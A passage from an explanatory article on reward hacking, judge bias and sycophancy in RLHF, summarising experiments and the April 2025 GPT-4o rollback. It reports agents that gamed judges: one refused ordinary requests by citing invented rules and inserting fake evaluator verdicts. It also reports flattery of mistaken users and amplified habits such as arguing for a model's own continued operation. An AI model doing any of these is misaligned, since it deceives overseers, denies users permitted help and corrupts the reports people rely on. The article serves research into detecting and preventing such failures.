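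Finally, the pass rates might not stay fixed. The agent could learn to overclaim more persuasively, which would speed up the growth. But some biases do not grow. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that false passes from faulty code tests did not increase during training.

### How a preference becomes a bias in the reward

Optimisation amplifies a bias that is already in the reward. In RLHF, that bias can come from the people who compare outputs. Suppose that 60 per cent of the time, labellers prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user to one that corrects the user. A Bradley–Terry reward model then learns to score agreement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Although this preference is mild, training at β = 5 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 five times, so a model that agreed with mistaken users 20 per cent of the time would end up doing so about 65 per cent of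 the time.

Shapira and colleagues define the labellers' bias as the average of these log-odds, taken only over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the labellers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and there is enough data, the bias equals the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. Even when the formula fits badly, the bias still passes into the reward if it exceeds the reward model's error.

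The agreeing answer's win rate is not a safe substitute for this average. Suppose four-fifths of agreeing answers beat the correction 70 per cent of the time, while the remaining fifth are so poor that they win only 2 per cent. Agreeing answers then win 56 per cent of all comparisons, but their average reward is lower than the correction's because the logarithmic scale gives more weight to the heavy defeats.

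The bias favours whatever the user believes, so a dataset with equal numbers of users on each side of a debate can still teach the reward model that agreement is good. Shapira and colleagues suggest that labellers may find an agreeing answer more supportive, or may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that if shared misconceptions are a major cause, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers.

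There is mixed evidence on how biased labellers are. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described pairs of answers in a human preference dataset by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected the labellers' choices. All else equal, labellers were somewhat more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they were also more likely to prefer truthful ones.

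*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) took into account whether agreement was appropriate. An automated grader, which matched human judgements about 92 per cent of the time, rated how far each answer in three preference datasets went along with the user. In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Among the rest, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful answer, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries, it won only 52 per cent of the time.

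Much of this preference was harmless, because it was often strongest where the user was right. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the datasets differed. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer was preferred more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment the less agreeable answer was preferred more often, by 2.3 points. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and across all claims the margin was slightly larger in HH-RLHF. Even a preference for agreeing with correct users carries some risk, because a model may learn from it to associate agreement in general with reward, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out.

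Replacing human labellers with a rubric does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Training on such rubrics produced a small bias toward agreeing with users who were wrong, and this bias grew with more training steps.

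### Tests of the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement over correction. In their prompts, the user asked a factual question, such as whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and either added a mistaken guess or replied "Are you sure?" to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's view and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

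They then split the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher, and applied best-of-N to a separate model. As N grew, the model became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on those where correction did. This matches the theory and implies that optimisation made the answers more truthful on most of these prompts. Over the full set, however, the model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

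The 30 to 40 per cent figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they may also differ in tone or length, and a reward model might be responding to an encouraging style. Some prompts have no clear right answer, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are also small by current standards, and those that leading developers use may behave differently.

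*CriticHack* (2026) tested the exponential formula on robots rewarded by models that score their behaviour from images. One of these models, Robometer, gave higher scores when the robot stacked a block from a particular position, whichever block it was. The formula therefore predicts that optimisation will increase wrong-block failures only when the wrong block is in that position. The study calculated such predictions from the untrained robot's attempts and compared them with the results after optimisation in 26 settings. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly, was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success.

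These are strong results, but the study set β in each case to match the increase in reward the run had reached, so the formula predicted which behaviours would grow for a given gain in reward, not how large that gain would be. The formula should also work best where optimisation only chooses among things the robot already does. The study describes it as a first approximation for full fine-tuning, because training can create new behaviour.

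### A penalty that cancels the bias

If the reward overrates a behaviour by a known amount, a team can subtract that amount. Shapira and colleagues ask for the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Of all the agents that agree with mistaken users no more often than the starting model does, they find the one closest in KL divergence to the agent that ordinary training would produce. There is only one such agent, and a team can obtain it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief:

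λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₁ is not greater than m₀.

Here m₁ and m₀ are again the average weights of answers with and without the behaviour. In the refund example, the penalty per overclaim is log(0.8/0.6), about 0.29, which has the same effect as discarding one in four of the overclaiming episodes that pass. Honest and overclaiming episodes would then have equal weight, so overclaiming would stay at 20 per cent and true success at 56 per cent however many rounds the team ran. The penalty only prevents overclaiming from increasing, whereas the random judge nearly eliminated it without any correction.

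Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts on which the user is wrong. They did not test it in training, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried something similar in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. To test this, they told a chat model that the user liked or disliked each of 300 poems, then asked it for feedback. Under best-of-N with up to 32 draws, the user's opinion had a growing influence on the feedback as N increased with the ordinary reward, but a shrinking influence with the penalised one.

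The difficulty with any such penalty is detecting the behaviour. To detect sycophancy, the detector has to recognise agreement, which may be implicit, and the team has to know that the user is wrong. For the refund agent, the detector has to recognise claims that the agent never confirmed. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make systematic errors, which training may then exploit. Suppose the refund team's detector always catches one style of overclaim and always misses another, and each style starts in 10 per cent of episodes. The penalty stops the first style from growing relative to honest episodes, but the odds of the second style relative to honest episodes still grow by a factor of 4/3 each round. After ten rounds the agent would overclaim in 70 per cent of its episodes, compared with 82 per cent without the penalty, and nearly all of those overclaims would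 be in the style the detector misses.

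## What happens when the judge learns from the agent's outputs

A judge that stays fixed during training keeps the biases it started with. In ordinary RLHF, though, the judge is a reward model that learns from people's comparisons of the agent's outputs, and this creates a second loop. The agent's tendencies determine which outputs people compare, their choices shape the reward model, and the reward model trains the agent.

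Suppose the refund agent's successful episodes usually end with a confident announcement, while its failed ones end vaguely. Reviewers check every refund in the billing system and label every pair correctly. They still pick the confident episode almost every time, so a reward model can predict their labels well from confidence alone. The bias comes from the agent's habit rather than from any reviewer's preference for confidence, and an agent trained on that reward can earn more by sounding confident when the refund has failed.

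Hahm and colleagues call it alignment tampering when the model in training influences the preference data and RLHF then strengthens unwanted behaviour. This can happen without the model knowing that it is in training, although the name suggests intent.

### A habit that accompanies good answers

To study the effect, Hahm and colleagues trained such a habit into a model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing the phrase "can you". The first kind was accurate and safe and kept mentioning "AI". The second avoided the word and told the user to do something harmful. For prompts without the phrase, the training examples contained only the second kind.

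They then ran standard RLHF. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts from HH-RLHF, and GPT-4.1, standing in for human labellers, ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. They paired the best and worst answers to each prompt. In 41.21 per cent of pairs only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.12 per cent only the rejected one did.

Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. Human labellers produced much the same imbalance. When 20 people picked the best and worst answers for about 1,000 prompts, the two shares were 36.05 and 1.31 per cent.

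Training on these comparisons raised the bias rate, the share of answers containing "AI", from 0.194 to 1.00 under both PPO and DPO. Best-of-16 raised it from 0.20 to 0.60. Only about a fifth of HH-RLHF prompts contain "can you", so the bias must have spread to prompts where it had been uncommon. As the bias grew, the answers also beat the original model's more and more often in GPT-4.1's comparisons, so a team that tracked only quality would have considered the run successful.

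The effect did not depend on the word or the trigger phrase. Best-of-N also amplified nine other habits, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla and Coca-Cola, and arguments for the model's own continued operation. In a version without the trigger, the bias rate rose from 45.4 to 97.2 per cent.

It did depend on the link with quality. Hahm and colleagues built one model whose "AI" answers were only slightly better than its other answers, and another whose two kinds of answer were about equally good.

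| Link between "AI" and quality | Pairs where only the preferred answer has "AI" | Pairs where only the rejected answer has "AI" | Bias rate, from one draw to best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41.21% | 0.12% | 20% to 60% |
| Weak | 22.56% | 0.66% | 11.0% to 33.2% |
| None | 5.74% | 9.21% | no increase |

A slight advantage is enough because a comparison records a narrow win in the same way as a landslide.

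### The agent's habit and the judge's preference

The word could spread because the reward model has learned to reward it, or because the agent's good answers contain it. Hahm and colleagues tested the two explanations separately.

The first test replaced the reward model with four public ones that had not been trained on the agent's outputs. When two answers differed only in the word "AI", these models scored the one containing it higher in 13 to 30 per cent of cases. Best-of-N still raised the bias rate, because the agent's answers with "AI" were otherwise so much better that they got higher scores despite the word. By the covariance rule, a behaviour becomes more common whenever the answers that show it score higher on average.

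They then tested the judge's learned preference alone by using PPO to train two models without the habit on reward models that had learned from the skewed pairs. By the time answer quality peaked, the bias rate had risen from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. So training with a biased judge can give an agent a habit it didn't have before, though the rise was far smaller than in the original agent.

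When content was matched, the original reward model gave answers with "AI" an average score of 5.84 and answers without it 5.23, a gap of 0.6. For the agent's actual answers, the averages were 6.57 and −1.91, a gap of about 8.5. Most of the pressure to use "AI" therefore seems to have come from the quality of the answers that contained it.

A small share of skewed pairs is enough to bias a judge. Hahm and colleagues took ordinary preference data and added pairs in which only the preferred answer contained the word "AI". When these pairs made up 5 per cent of the data, best-of-N amplified the bias about as much as it did with the fully skewed dataset. This is probably because "AI" is rare in the ordinary pairs, so the reward model learns about the word almost entirely from the skewed ones.

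Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the link, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. Their main experiment was also extreme, because the alternative to an "AI" answer was often harmful. Some evidence suggests that milder links occur naturally. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models chose the more structured of two answers 89.5 per cent of the time and the more verbose one 60.1 per cent of the time, and it looked for the source of such biases in the training data of widely used reward models. Hahm and colleagues also cite Fulay and colleagues, who found that reward models trained to prefer truthful statements can show a political bias. Neither study traced a habit from an agent's outputs into its judge and back, so the full loop has not been demonstrated outside constructed cases.

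### Retraining the judge on fresh comparisons

An obvious remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on comparisons of the agent's latest outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their agent had 410 million parameters and its reward models had 70 or 160 million. A much larger reward model supplied the labels and served as the standard of true quality.

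Retraining the judge on the agent's outputs helped. An agent that moved far from its starting point scored below zero on true quality after one round, but its score stayed positive after four. The most reliable method kept the comparisons from every round and restarted the agent from its original weights each time. Agents that continued from the previous round's weights did not recover once they had overoptimised. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

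Fresh labels work in this setting because they correct the judge's mistakes. When the reward model overrates an output, that output loses its comparisons, and the next reward model learns from those results. In the tampering experiment, the "AI" answers were better, so accurate labels could not correct anything.

When Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds of the same procedure, the bias rate rose as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, then more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By the fifth round, the share of pairs in which only the preferred answer had "AI" had fallen from 41.21 to 16.88 per cent, while the share in which both answers had it had grown from 3.12 to 64.52 per cent. Pairs with "AI" in both answers don't show whether the word is good. They came from agents that used the word almost every time, and they diluted the misleading pairs that remained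 in the data. Answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

Three reward models designed to resist reward hacking did no better. InfoRM is meant to keep only the information in an answer that helps predict preferences. The word "AI" helps predict them in this data, so InfoRM is unlikely to discard it. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds training pairs in which the losing answer is a good reply to some other prompt, so that features of good answers also appear in losing ones.

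Under PPO, the bias rate reached 1.0 with WARM, and the win rate against the original model exceeded 0.90. With InfoRM and RRM, the bias rates were lower, at 0.59 and 0.67, but so were the win rates, at 0.64 and 0.70. Under best-of-N, all three amplified the bias almost identically. On their project page, Hahm and colleagues conclude that changing the reward model is not enough, and that developers probably have to separate quality from the bias when they generate answers, label them or train on them.

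They also tried to detect the problem by checking whether an agent's answers to a prompt fall into two distinct groups with different rewards. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered model and two for an ordinary one, but more than half of the 50 lacked the trigger phrase.

### Judges that label their own training data

Collecting new human comparisons every round costs money, so some methods let the judge supply its own labels. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model scores a batch of the agent's current answers, drops the ambiguous ones, sorts the rest into good and bad, and trains on the result. If the judge overrates answers that overclaim, it will label them good and may become more confident in its mistake.

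In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied loops of this kind in simulated robotics and driving. A robot arm practised putting objects in a basket, and a classifier judged which attempts had succeeded. The robot trained on the attempts that passed, and the classifier trained on its own labels. In one round, the classifier passed 65 of 196 failures because the robot had begun to hold the object at the edge of the basket, where it looked as if it were inside. In another run, the classifier's new training data contained no failures, and for three rounds it could not recognise the next robot's failures.

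However, retraining was not the main cause of these errors. When Huang and colleagues kept the classifier fixed, only 7 of 114 decisions about whether to keep a new robot changed, and every run kept the same robots. The robots also got better at the task overall, despite the faulty judge.

The source of the labels mattered more in the driving loop, where a learned critic predicted how well each system drove. In the first round, a critic retrained on its own preferences overstated the improvement by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.045 for a critic retrained on true scores. The first critic accepted one new system in each of its three runs, and all three drove worse in an unfamiliar city than the systems they replaced. The second critic correctly accepted none, since no candidate was an improvement. In later rounds both critics became too pessimistic, so this kind of error does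 not always grow in one direction.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) reports the best results for a judge that learns alongside the agent. One model invents difficult tasks, a second answers them, and a reward model judges the answers. The reward model trains on new pairs of answers, whose ranking is fixed in advance by how each answer was produced. The second model's answer ranks above one from the task-writer, which has not been trained to answer. An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above one written in a single attempt.

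This method beat earlier ones by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on open-ended tasks. It kept improving through at least ten rounds, while the earlier methods got worse after two. The gain on checkable tasks is the stronger evidence, because an agent can't achieve it just by producing answers that a judge scores highly. But the fixed order is an assumption about quality, so the judge can still learn a bias. If assembled answers also tend to be longer, for example, the judge may learn to reward length.

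### Agents that judge themselves

An agent can also act as its own judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write answers, score them against grading instructions and train on its own preferences with DPO. They reported that after three rounds the model was better at both following instructions and judging. It also overtook Claude 2 and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard where another language model picks the winners. The results did not carry over well to mathematics, according to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025).

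Self-judging has worked since then, particularly when it supplies only a small part of the reward. *StraTA* (2026) trains agents mainly on whether they complete the task, and adds a small reward based on their own judgements of their steps. Over the first 50 training steps, the accuracy of those judgements rose from 72.6 to 90.1 per cent, with GPT-5.5 as the reference. *Grad2Reward* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned almost as much from its own judgements as from those of much larger models. But *S3Gym* (2026) found that agents often misjudged the value of their own actions, and that the accuracy of these judgements was only weakly related to how much the agents improved.

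*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how training can fail when a model's judgements of its own answers supply the whole reward. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer school maths problems and judge its answers without seeing the solutions, then trained it with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and checked the answers separately. After two rounds, the model accepted 94 per cent of its answers, up from 72 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's scores did not inflate.

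The wrong answers also became more convincing to other models. The false-pass rate rose from 76 to 92 per cent for a Gemma judge, from 48 to 57 per cent for a Llama judge, and from 57 to 77 per cent for a larger Qwen model. When Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, 55 per cent of the wrong answers still passed. A judge that took no part in the training can therefore miss the same errors as the agent.

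The more often the agent is wrong, the more its scores can inflate, because a judge can give false passes only to failures. With step-by-step reasoning, the same model got about 84 per cent of a related set of problems right, and its pass rate ended up less than nine points too high. The outcome also varies by chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a Gemma model, the scores inflated in three of the runs, so one run without inflation is weak evidence that a set-up is safe.

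Judge capability may matter too. *RLSR* (2025) found that agents quickly learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, while GPT-4o resisted. Zhou's largest judge had only 14 billion parameters, so the two results are compatible.

Zhou greatly reduced false passes by making the judge write down its own answer before assessing the agent's. With this rule, the judge passed 1.2 per cent of the trained agent's wrong answers, compared with 71.9 per cent when it was merely told to recompute the answer. In a stricter version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the agent's answer, which was accepted only if the two matched. When this version was used as the reward, it passed none of roughly 380 wrong answers, but the agent did not become more accurate. The method requires a judge that can solve the task and an answer that a program can match. Refund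 conversations and research reports have no such answer.

Even a real rise in accuracy during training can be misleading. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small models against small judges and found that the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 13 points in one case and 23 in another. The accuracy of each model's single most likely answer hardly changed, with no detectable gain. Training had made the models give their most likely answers more consistently.

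Training one model as both agent and judge may cause problems even when the reward is sound. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) rewarded a small coding model based on real test results, and in one version also trained it to compare programs and repair failed ones. After five rounds, that version's KL divergence from the original model was about 34 times that of the version trained on test results alone. It kept improving on its training problems but solved 77.1 per cent of new ones, compared with 79.6 per cent before training. The drop was only about four problems in a single run, and the extra training gave repair far more weight than comparison, so the result is weak evidence that learning to judge caused the drop.

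Using a relative of the agent as the judge carries some of the same risk. Judges tend to favour models that learned from their own or a relative's outputs, a bias that *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures with a leakage score. The score averaged 19.3 per cent when the training data came from a model derived from the judge and the instructions were the same. It averaged 8.9 per cent when the data came from a model in the same series, and 2.8 per cent when it came from another series in the same family. A more distant judge reduces this favouritism but can still have other exploitable biases. When Zhou trained a Qwen agent against a Llama judge, the judge's pass rate ended about 40 points above the agent's true accuracy.

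## Training runs in which a judge's score was the reward

To observe overoptimisation, researchers need two scores for the same outputs: the one the agent trains on, and a better one that stays out of training. A single run can produce hundreds of thousands of outputs, too many for people to grade, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the truth. They had this "gold" scorer label about 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained the agent on one of the smaller models and used the gold scorer to track its real progress.

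The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Simple formulas fitted the gold curves well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the agent and its starting model, then

best-of-N: gain in gold score = d × (A − B × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (A − B × log d).

A reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and B how quickly the smaller model's errors reduce the gain. The gold score returns to its starting value at twice the distance of its peak with best-of-N, and at about 2.7 times that distance with reinforcement learning. Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score the agent reached at a given distance, and had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

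Many later experiments use this design, including the iterated RLHF study by Wolf and colleagues. The design's weak point is that the gold scorer is also a model, so an output that both scorers overrate counts as an improvement.

### A reasoning judge and a deceived gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the gold-scorer design to test whether judges that reason before scoring are safer to train on. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 outputs on a scale from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce the scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's. Three small agents then trained on the judges' scores for up to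 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded them on 1,000 new prompts.

The judges that scored without reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking. Most agents eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their gold scores fell. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, but every agent ended up hacking its judge, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

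With the reasoning judges, the gold scores rose too, slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read the outputs of the agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits. The refusals cited an invented rule that the request had supposedly broken, and included text that looked like an evaluator's verdict approving the refusal. This pattern was consistent across the more than 100 outputs they inspected. The gold judge rated these answers highly although they were useless to the person asking, so a chart of the two scores would look like a success.

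The gold judge's instructions already contained a rule against manipulative outputs, because early trials had produced some. Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at this specific pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a language model compares each answer with one from a baseline model, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama agent's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6 per cent of the time. The agent, which has 8 billion parameters, thus ranked above Gemini 2.5, at 85.2 per cent, and just below OpenAI's o3, at 92.4. It scored only 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's hard prompts. But a second Llama agent, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8. This agent's outputs included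 invented requirements that its answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and so favoured the answer.

The judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did little to predict these problems. Liu and colleagues measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Agents' gold scores late in training |
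|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

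The judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge most often, but agents still hacked it in the usual way. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in how often they agreed with the gold judge, but using their scores as rewards produced opposite results.

Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to have caused the difference. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge probably also acquires its weaknesses, so an agent that learns to fool one would often fool the other. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. It does show that the gold-scorer design can prove reward hacking when the two scores diverge but cannot rule it out when they rise together.

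Training against judges that reasoned longer before scoring gave better results by the gold judge's standard. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens (words or parts of words) led to worse reward hacking than judges that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote about 980 led to the highest gold scores. Some of the highest gold scores came from deception, so it is unclear how much of this improvement was real.

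The agents and judges in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer judges may detect this trick. The two agents built on Qwen models scored well below the Llama agent on Arena-Hard, so training on a reasoning judge doesn't always produce deception that transfers so well. Still, a fairly weak agent found a way to fool much stronger judges, apparently by trying enough outputs and keeping what scored well.

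### Biases added on purpose

Wang and colleagues added the bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge gives each output an ordinary score, which they call the clean score. A second judge checks whether the output has a chosen feature and, if so, adds a bonus of 0.5. The agent trains on the total. The clean score can still be wrong about quality, but the researchers know exactly what they added and can watch the agent learn to exploit it.

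Wang and colleagues tested four biases, which favored specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular output format. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two kinds of task, following detailed instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) and answering health questions (HealthBench), and added one bias in each setting. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. The model did not learn to exploit the bonus for blessings on the instruction tasks or the bonus for format on the health questions. They suspect that these features were so rare in the model's outputs that it would have needed much longer to find them.

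They dated the start of hacking to the first training step at which the total score had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring outputs. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Task | Added bias | Start of hacking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
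| Instructions | Specific words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Health | Specific words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Blessings | Step 68 | 1.02 |

The odds ratio measures how closely the feature accompanied real success in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a successful output has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful outputs than in failures, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

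On each kind of task, the higher the odds ratio, the earlier the hacking began. The covariance rule suggests why. If p is the share of outputs with the feature, and D is the average clean score of those outputs minus that of the others, the covariance between the feature and the total score is

p(1 − p) × (D + 0.5).

When the feature tends to accompany failure, D is negative and cancels part of the bonus, so the feature spreads more slowly. When it tends to accompany success, D adds to the bonus. The same effect spread the word "AI" in the alignment tampering experiment, where no judge needed to favour the word. The factor p(1 − p) is also consistent with the two settings without hacking, since a rare feature spreads slowly however large the bonus is.

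Six runs are few, and the order is less clear when the two kinds of task are combined. But the pattern held when Wang and colleagues changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 in some runs. The features that spread first are likely to be those that go with good work, so they look harmless in early samples. Features that go with bad work can take hundreds of steps to appear. A team that stopped checking its training after 400 steps would have missed the self-praise in both runs.

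Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 per cent over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, which took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent whatever the size of the bonus. When the researchers asked the untrained agent to produce each feature, it succeeded with the format 66 per cent of the time and with the other three at least 95 per cent of the time. An agent that finds the format easier might therefore exploit the same bias sooner.

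Hacking also made the agents less capable. The next table gives IFBench scores for the agents trained on instructions and HealthBench scores for those trained on health questions. IFBench is a separate test of instruction following.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Specific words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
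| Format | 27.3 | – |
| Blessings | – | 43.2 |

Every agent that hacked its judge when trained on instructions ended up worse than before training. On health questions, agents trained with the biases for specific words and blessings still improved, but by less, while the bias for self-praise left the agent worse than before training. The damage was harder to see on Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the winner. The self-praising agent trained on instructions scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the agent trained without an added bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may also favor self-praise.

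They also built an agent to find the start of hacking from the training logs. It was given the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the identity of the bias. It compared early outputs with late ones, proposed a suspicious feature, counted how often the feature occurred and narrowed down when it began to spread. The best version found hacking in all six runs and missed the reference dates by a total of 120 steps. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps. Hacking started gradually in that run, and the 12 combinations of thresholds themselves gave dates ranging from step 301 to step 443.

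Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also detected hacking in every run but dated it less accurately, with total errors of 198 to 420 steps depending on the underlying model. Two simpler monitors that examined each training step separately missed it in three runs. Comparing outputs over time therefore seems to matter, because an output containing self-praise may look fine until one notices that nearly all outputs now contain it. Each of the six runs had exactly one planted bias, so these results do not show how well the detector would handle several biases at once or how often it would flag a healthy run.

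Reward hacking is sometimes harder to produce than this. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced less hacking than EleutherAI had expected. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one coding problem to another. In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily.

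CHERRL's agent was also a Qwen 3 model, but its task was easier in one respect. A judge biased toward self-praise rewards it on every prompt, so the agent can keep earning the bonus with a single habit, whereas a loophole in one program's tests may not work on the next problem. This would make a judge's stylistic biases easier to exploit than scattered coding loopholes, although the two projects differ in too many ways to confirm this. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models did learn to exploit loopholes in four controlled environments, and warns that the resulting risks can be hard to detect with standard performance monitoring.

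### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory involved users' approval rather than an automated judge. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two accounts of what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

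According to the second account, OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and how it weights them matters a great deal. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

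ChatGPT users rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues expect shared misconceptions to cause the most bias in this situation. In its first account, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run automated evaluations, which looked good, and a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and no evaluation used in the release decision measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

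The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users like flattery, a flattering model does well on their ratings in training and again in the trial. Liu and colleagues' gold judge failed similarly because the same deception worked on it and on the judge used to train the agent.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version of the model. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release even when the metrics looked good. It did not promise to stop using ratings as a reward, but it did promise to give testers' judgement more weight, add tests for sycophancy to its release process, improve its trials with users, and let some users try updates early and comment on them.

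These accounts are valuable because OpenAI, which ran the training, wrote them, but they include no experiment that removed only the user ratings. The ratings are therefore a plausible cause, consistent with the theory, and OpenAI described them as one of several.

### Training on a grader and learning about the grader

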